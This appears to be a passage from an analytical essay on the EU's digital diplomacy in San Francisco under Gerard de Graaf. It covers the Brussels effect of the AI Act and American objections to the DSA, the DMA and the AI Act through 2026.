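Engler's article and Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) both predate ChatGPT and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung were more confident than Engler. They thought both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act, above all among large American companies with high-risk systems. They thought the effect was more likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers than for credit scoring, because credit scoring markets are more regional. They also expected China to copy the EU more readily than the United States would.

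Engler expected the Act to have a limited effect outside Europe. He thought international platforms would change worldwide and most websites would disclose that their chatbots were machines, but firms with localised software would follow the Act only where they had to. He also pointed out that foreign companies and governments help to write the technical standards on which the Act relies, so the EU would not be alone in setting the rules for AI in products.

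Almada and Radu, writing as the Act neared adoption, also predicted a limited effect, strongest for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They expected almost none from the bans, since a company can still sell a banned system wherever it is legal. Their main worry was that other countries might copy the Act's treatment of fundamental rights as a matter of product safety, which they thought protects those rights poorly.

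Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, is more sceptical. He argues that customers can swap one AI model for another and that firms can easily tailor applications to each market, so AI lacks the network effects that helped the GDPR spread. He adds that the Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards for later, which makes it hard to copy. He expects regulators to learn from one another, with the EU as one participant among several, and the labelling rules of 2026 fit that description well.

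Crum's discussion of divisibility is mostly about applications, while Almada and Radu stress that small firms build on a few very large models and can't make European versions of them. Both can be right, though they seem to contradict each other. In that case, the Act's influence on companies should be strongest for frontier models and weak for most of the products built on them.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

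In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it is still bound by the Act. According to a Thomson Reuters Foundation study described in Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, the signatories wanted to keep their access to the European market. De Graaf had said much the same about the platforms and the DSA and DMA. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, the tests it runs under the code also cover the version Americans use. But Americans gain no rights from this, and the developer can still vary the product built around the model.

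It is too early to test the forecasts for high-risk systems, because the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. No company has to meet them in Europe yet, so hardly any have a reason to meet them elsewhere. The delay also makes the Act a less attractive model for foreign legislators, who can see the EU hesitating over it. Crum reported in 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause under pressure from Washington and from European companies and politicians.

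Some legislatures have still followed the Act. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* says that Chile's legislators, for example, emulated the law to a significant extent.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, which has the broadest figures on companies, studied the disclosures of 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47 per cent of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. Only 13 per cent of all the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those cited the Act, which leaves roughly 100 non-EU companies, or about 3 per cent of the sample. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many of the American ones do substantial business in Europe, so it probably binds a good number of them. A company may also cite the Act in a governance report without applying its rules to customers outside Europe.

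## How he answered American objections

American critics have objected that EU digital rules target American firms and that de Graaf's office enforces those rules on American soil. They have also accused the EU of steering American law through California and of killing innovation with regulation. De Graaf replied mostly between 2022 and 2024 and mostly about the DSA and the DMA.

### Whether the rules target American firms

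In August 2023, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the DSA and the DMA "expressly designed to weaken American companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Blasts FTC for Colluding With EU to Target American Businesses*. He thought the definition of a gatekeeper let European and Chinese companies carry on much as before. He cited a study that estimated the DMA could cost American companies $22 billion to $50 billion. In the same study, 16 per cent of the European companies surveyed said they would switch from an American supplier to a Chinese one because of those costs.

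Democrats had similar worries. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2021 that the two laws would fall disproportionately on American firms.

De Graaf told MLex in September 2022 that it was a "myth" that the EU was going after only American companies. He said the DMA's criteria were objective and would cover more than Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. He expected 10 to 15 gatekeepers, including some Chinese companies, a few European ones and "maybe the odd Japanese company". According to CEPA, he acknowledged the same month that most gatekeepers were American, but added that many American companies were pushing for the DMA because they depended on the gatekeepers.

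De Graaf was right that the DMA catches companies besides American ones, but it catches far fewer of them than he expected. At the end of 2025 there were seven gatekeepers, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026): Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Five of them are American, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is Chinese. Booking.com has its head office in Amsterdam but an American parent company, so the list has one European company at most, and no Japanese one.

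He did better on the DSA. He expected the Commission to designate 20 to 30 very large platforms, perhaps a few more, and by mid-2024 it had designated more than 20, including TikTok and the Chinese retailer Shein. CSIS's *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions* lists EU investigations of four Chinese-owned platforms, though its author, Emily Benson, thinks the EU first aimed its rules for large platforms at American companies.

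The DMA does not openly discriminate against American companies, because it applies to any company above a certain size, wherever its head office is. But most companies that large are American, and legislators may have chosen the threshold because they knew whom it would catch, which is roughly what Cruz suspects. The list of gatekeepers doesn't show whether he is right, since it would look much the same if legislators had only wanted to regulate the largest platforms.

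The Commission's decisions in doubtful cases are better evidence. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, although neither met the DMA's numerical thresholds. Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission was planning to designate both. But in February 2026 it declined to designate Apple Ads and Apple Maps, which had met the thresholds. The Commission clearly has more discretion than de Graaf's word "objective" suggests, and has used it both for and against American companies.

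Nagrath (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, arguing that the costs fall heavily on American firms because they are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU.

Like the DMA's, the Act's computing threshold for the most capable models is formally neutral but in practice applies mostly to American companies. It is arguably more neutral than the DMA's because it depends on how much computing went into a model, not on the company's market value or number of European users. A small French laboratory would cross it by training a large enough model. As computing gets cheaper, more Chinese and European developers should also cross the threshold if it stays fixed. However, the Commission can designate a model that falls below it, as it can with gatekeepers under the DMA.

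De Graaf does not appear to have answered this version of the complaint, but his remarks about the DMA would serve quite well as a reply.

### Whether his office enforces EU law in America

Cruz wrote to de Graaf himself on 22 August 2023, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published, he said the EU appeared to have opened the San Francisco office mainly as a "regulatory enforcement bureau on U.S. soil". His evidence was circumstantial:

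- **Timing:** the office opened six weeks after EU governments approved the DMA and four weeks before they approved the DSA.
- **Location:** the EU had never before opened a second office in a country where it already had a delegation.
- **Staff:** Cruz called de Graaf the two laws' "chief architect and head cheerleader". He complained that the office was hiring young Europeans "passionate about digital policies and tech regulation" instead of experienced diplomats.
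- **Activities:** the office had held a briefing on the DMA within two months of opening, and its staff were reportedly meeting lawmakers in California and Washington state.
- **De Graaf's own words:** in July 2022 he had described the EU's role as being "to try and facilitate the implementation and the compliance".

Cruz made seven requests and set a deadline of 5 September, two weeks away. He asked what the office had done to further the DSA and the DMA. He also asked for the names, dates and purposes of visits to the office by federal and state officials and company representatives, and for the same details of meetings held elsewhere. He requested all the office's communications with American companies and governments about a list of EU laws and policies. The AI Act, then still a draft, appeared only in that list in Cruz's letter. The same day, he wrote to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal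 Trade Commission, accusing her agency of colluding with the EU by sending officials to Brussels.

De Graaf does not appear to have replied in public. The CNBC profile that Newsio reposted came out three days after the letter and does not mention it.

He had denied the charge well before Cruz made it. He told MLex in September 2022 that he was not there to enforce. The following month he told Bloomberg that he did not plan to be Europe's "policeman on the ground", according to Techzine's *EU’s Silicon Valley outpost braces for wave of lawsuits from big tech*. (Bloomberg Law's *EU’s Digital Diplomat to Silicon Valley Braces for Tech Lawsuits* (2022) dates that interview to 17 October.) His remark to EU Cyber Direct that the office was no "sheriff outpost" also seems to predate Cruz's letter. These denials do not answer any of Cruz's questions about whom the office had met and why.

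Cruz treated the July 2022 remark about compliance as an admission, but De Graaf had never hidden that part of his job. Techzine describes guiding companies through their questions about the DSA and the DMA as one of his main tasks. Helping companies comply is normally quite different from enforcement, but the two are closer under the DMA, because the Commission calls its "regulatory dialogue" with gatekeepers "instrumental in monitoring" their compliance. De Graaf told MLex that companies would have to redesign software and that these discussions could not wait until the rules applied, which sounds like an early part of the same dialogue.

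Visitors from Brussels sometimes went further than he did. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, came to San Francisco in June 2023, two months before the law's duties for large platforms began to apply. That week the EU put Twitter through a voluntary "stress test", and Breton said Europe would bar companies that broke the rules, according to Axios' *New EU laws pose a test for Twitter and other U.S. platforms* (2023). De Graaf told Euronews in 2024 that the EU had spoken to platforms "at the highest level" before that June's European elections, and that "perhaps those visits have helped". Companies had good reason to listen at such meetings because the officials' colleagues could impose fines, even though the officials present could not.

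POLITICO Tech's *The EU diplomat wooing and warning Silicon Valley* (2023), a podcast released two weeks before Cruz's letter, described de Graaf's job as "part cop, part counselor, part hype man", though "part cop" overstates his powers.

On the AI Act, the best evidence for Cruz's suspicion came later, when the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reported that the San Francisco office was looking for an AI policy officer to "monitor developments relevant to compliance" by providers and deployers of generative AI. Such monitoring is closer to supervision than a public briefing. Still, an officer who notices a breach can only report it to Brussels, where the AI Office decides what to do.

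### Whether the EU steers American law through California

Hogg, of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, set out this objection in *Welcome to the EU-California Anti-Tech Alliance* (2023), published eight days after Cruz's letter. He combined the Brussels effect with a version of the California effect in which companies apply the state's rules across the United States, as carmakers have done with its emissions standards. If Brussels and Sacramento adopt the same rules, Hogg argued, they can regulate the American technology industry without a vote in Congress. He called this the "Brussels-Sacramento Axis" and named AI as its next target. He said de Graaf's team was already meeting California legislators about aligning state bills with the AI Act.

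His main evidence was privacy law. He described the GDPR and California's privacy act as "effectively identical", but a company that complied with one could easily break the other. Under the GDPR a company needs a legal ground before it uses personal data, while California mostly lets companies use the data until a customer objects. Californians can sue under their act only over certain data breaches, while Europeans have a much broader right to sue.

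The R Street Institute made the same case about a year later, after California's legislature passed SB 1047, the bill on the largest AI models that Governor Newsom then vetoed. The institute noted that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had welcomed the EU office to San Francisco. It wanted Congress to override both Europe and California with a federal AI policy.

Some of the article's quotations need care. It links the phrase about Europeans "passionate about digital policies" to de Graaf's search for staff, but Cruz's footnote traces those words to a post by the EU's delegation in Washington. It also quotes de Graaf as saying that "the name of the game is compliance" and that the Biden administration had "a lot of sympathy" for the EU's work. The original source of either remark is hard to find, but he made similar statements in two interviews. He told MLex that "we are in compliance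 mode", and he told Euronews that the Biden administration supported Europe's plans on AI and the DSA.

De Graaf has never denied courting California. In December 2023 he told a business audience that California was the state farthest from Europe geographically but closest to it in values, according to CalChamber's *Strong EU-California Relations Help Strengthen Both Economies* (2023). In the Euronews interview, he called the state's politicians "an important partner" and said that Washington was more or less at a standstill.

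De Graaf defended this work as a way to spare companies conflicting rules. By 2024 he was arguing that laws could hardly converge without similar definitions of AI. In 2022, after hearing that some 17 US states had introduced AI laws, he had told MLex that such fragmentation gave companies a reason to want federal legislation, since they would at least have "one set of rules for one market". The R Street Institute also wants a federal law, but one that blocks EU-style rules, while he would presumably like one that resembles them.

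A shared definition saves a company some work, because its lawyers need to decide only once whether a product counts as AI. But De Graaf's work on definitions can't resolve conflicts in which one government requires what another forbids. Lawyers on a panel in San Francisco in early 2026 thought such conflicts were starting to appear. According to Freshfields' *Caught between Brussels and Washington*, divergence between EU and American rules was "turning into contradiction" on subjects such as fairness testing, and companies could no longer treat EU law as a global baseline.

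Critics overstate de Graaf's role in Sacramento when they call it "steering." California's legislators decide what to pass, some of their staff had asked to meet him within weeks of his arrival, and the three AI bills he praised most in 2024 all failed. American companies also lobby in Brussels, where de Graaf remembers one of them bringing 25 lawyers to a meeting. The critics' stronger objection is that a foreign government is promoting its own regulations to state legislators partly because Congress will not adopt them. De Graaf said much the same but saw nothing wrong with it.

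### Whether regulation kills innovation

The R Street Institute pointed out that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and blamed European regulation for the gap. Associations of large American technology companies argue that the DSA and the DMA hold back innovation and make products worse and less secure, according to GMF's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. Nagrath warns that the AI Act's compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment and help China catch up.

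De Graaf's answer, reported by CEPA in September 2022, was about the DMA. He argued that a market leader nobody can dislodge has little reason to innovate while it can still earn plenty from "the old mousetrap". Smaller companies may have better ideas but depend on the leader to reach customers, for instance through its app store. If the law forces the leader to open up, challengers can compete on merit and everyone has to innovate.

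CEPA also reported that some critics expected the DMA to entrench the gatekeepers, because large companies had coped well with the GDPR. De Graaf insisted that the DMA would be different. There is a decent reason to think so, since the GDPR binds small companies as well as large ones, while the DMA imposes duties only on gatekeepers. The Commission's annual report gives examples of markets opening, such as better choice screens for web browsers and rules that let other companies' smartwatches work with iPhones. These are signs of easier access, but it is harder to show that more innovation followed.

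The argument does not apply well to the AI Act. The Act does not open app stores or give challengers rights against market leaders. Apart from some concessions for small firms, it applies the same high-risk rules to a start-up as to Microsoft, so its costs could even favour large companies. In this respect it is more like the GDPR than the DMA.

De Graaf's remarks to CNBC in August 2023 also suggest that AI was a different sort of market. He said the EU's big concern six months earlier had been that a "handful of companies" would dominate. Since then, free models had spread and the problem had changed. He described Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, as unique because its technology was so advanced, "not because of scale or a network effect".

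His argument does apply to how AI products reach their customers. In January 2026 he was on a panel about the DMA in San Francisco. The EEAS invitation, *Brussels to the Bay*, gave the example of an AI start-up with a strong product that still depends on a few app stores, operating systems and cloud providers. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* reports that a group of European regulators has voiced a similar worry about gatekeepers that build AI into their own services and control the cloud computing and data other developers need. These are good reasons to apply the DMA to AI markets, but they don't rebut the charge that the AI Act slows innovation.

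The Commission usually defends the Act by arguing that it builds trust. Henna Virkkunen has argued that good regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. That may be true of hospitals and banks, which are cautious buyers. But the Commission has also conceded part of the objection by promising to cut red tape and proposing to postpone the Act's high-risk rules.

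### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 de Graaf thought the EU had "successfully managed to clarify" to Americans that it was not targeting only their five largest technology companies. That confidence now looks misplaced, because the White House took up the complaint after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that month that EU regulation was "a form of taxation" on American companies. In February, Vice-President JD Vance said in Paris that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening screws" on them. Virkkunen replied for the Commission that companies doing business abroad have to respect local rules, and that EU rules apply equally to American, European and Chinese firms, according to Quartz. De Graaf had made the same argument in 2022.

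Some companies also became more critical of European rules. In 2023 de Graaf told CNBC that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had met Breton to discuss the DSA and that Elon Musk publicly supported the law. By early 2025 Zuckerberg was complaining of "institutionalized censorship" in Europe, and Meta's policy chief said the company would turn to the Trump administration if it felt unfairly targeted.

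In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple and Meta under the DMA. Meta's fine was €200 million. Brian Hughes, a spokesman for the US National Security Council, condemned "extraterritorial regulations that specifically target and undermine American companies". Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* quoted a US trade official as saying that the EU had again "raced ahead to set digital policy for the U.S." Within a few days of the fines, the administration had repeated nearly every objection that de Graaf had been answering since 2022.

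Trump went further in August 2025, when he threatened substantial tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission defended its "sovereign right" to make and enforce its own rules. The chip threat was potentially the more serious for AI because, as CSIS notes, Europe has no ready replacement for American AI infrastructure. IAPP's *Europe must drastically adapt enforcement strategy against Big Tech* describes a dilemma in which the Commission would lose its leverage over the companies if it backed down and worsen the trade war if it didn't.

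De Graaf took part in a public debate on AI regulation at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco on 6 October 2025, a few weeks after the threat. The other speakers included a Microsoft manager from Belgium and Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy at the libertarian Cato Institute. The organisers asked whether well-made rules could help innovators by building trust and giving them access to markets. The club's event page has no recording or transcript, so it does not show how de Graaf answered Huddleston or whether he mentioned tariffs.

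The only record of his remarks at the January 2026 DMA event is his office's summary, *Brussels to the Bay* (EEAS, 2026). He said the DMA was meant to give challengers a fair opportunity to compete, with predictable duties for gatekeepers and without needless fragmentation. He had made essentially the same case in 2022. The summary includes no comment from him on Trump's threats.

The Commission's conduct has been less steady. Officials said in January 2026 that they would step up enforcement of the DSA and the DMA despite American opposition, according to PYMNTS's *EU Plans to Step Up Enforcement of Digital Rules* (2026). But IAI's *Making Enforcement Negotiable* (2026) reports critics' claims that the pattern of DMA enforcement shifted after Trump's return, which would mean that American pressure has achieved more than Cruz's letter did.

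On AI, the Commission has kept arguing that Europe and the United States will end up with similar protections. Virkkunen said in September 2026 that Americans were arriving at the same protections through their courts and state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. She was speaking at a summit where the American government was arguing the opposite. She later promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite Washington's resistance, and by late November officials in Brussels were hoping for one after the American midterm elections, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.
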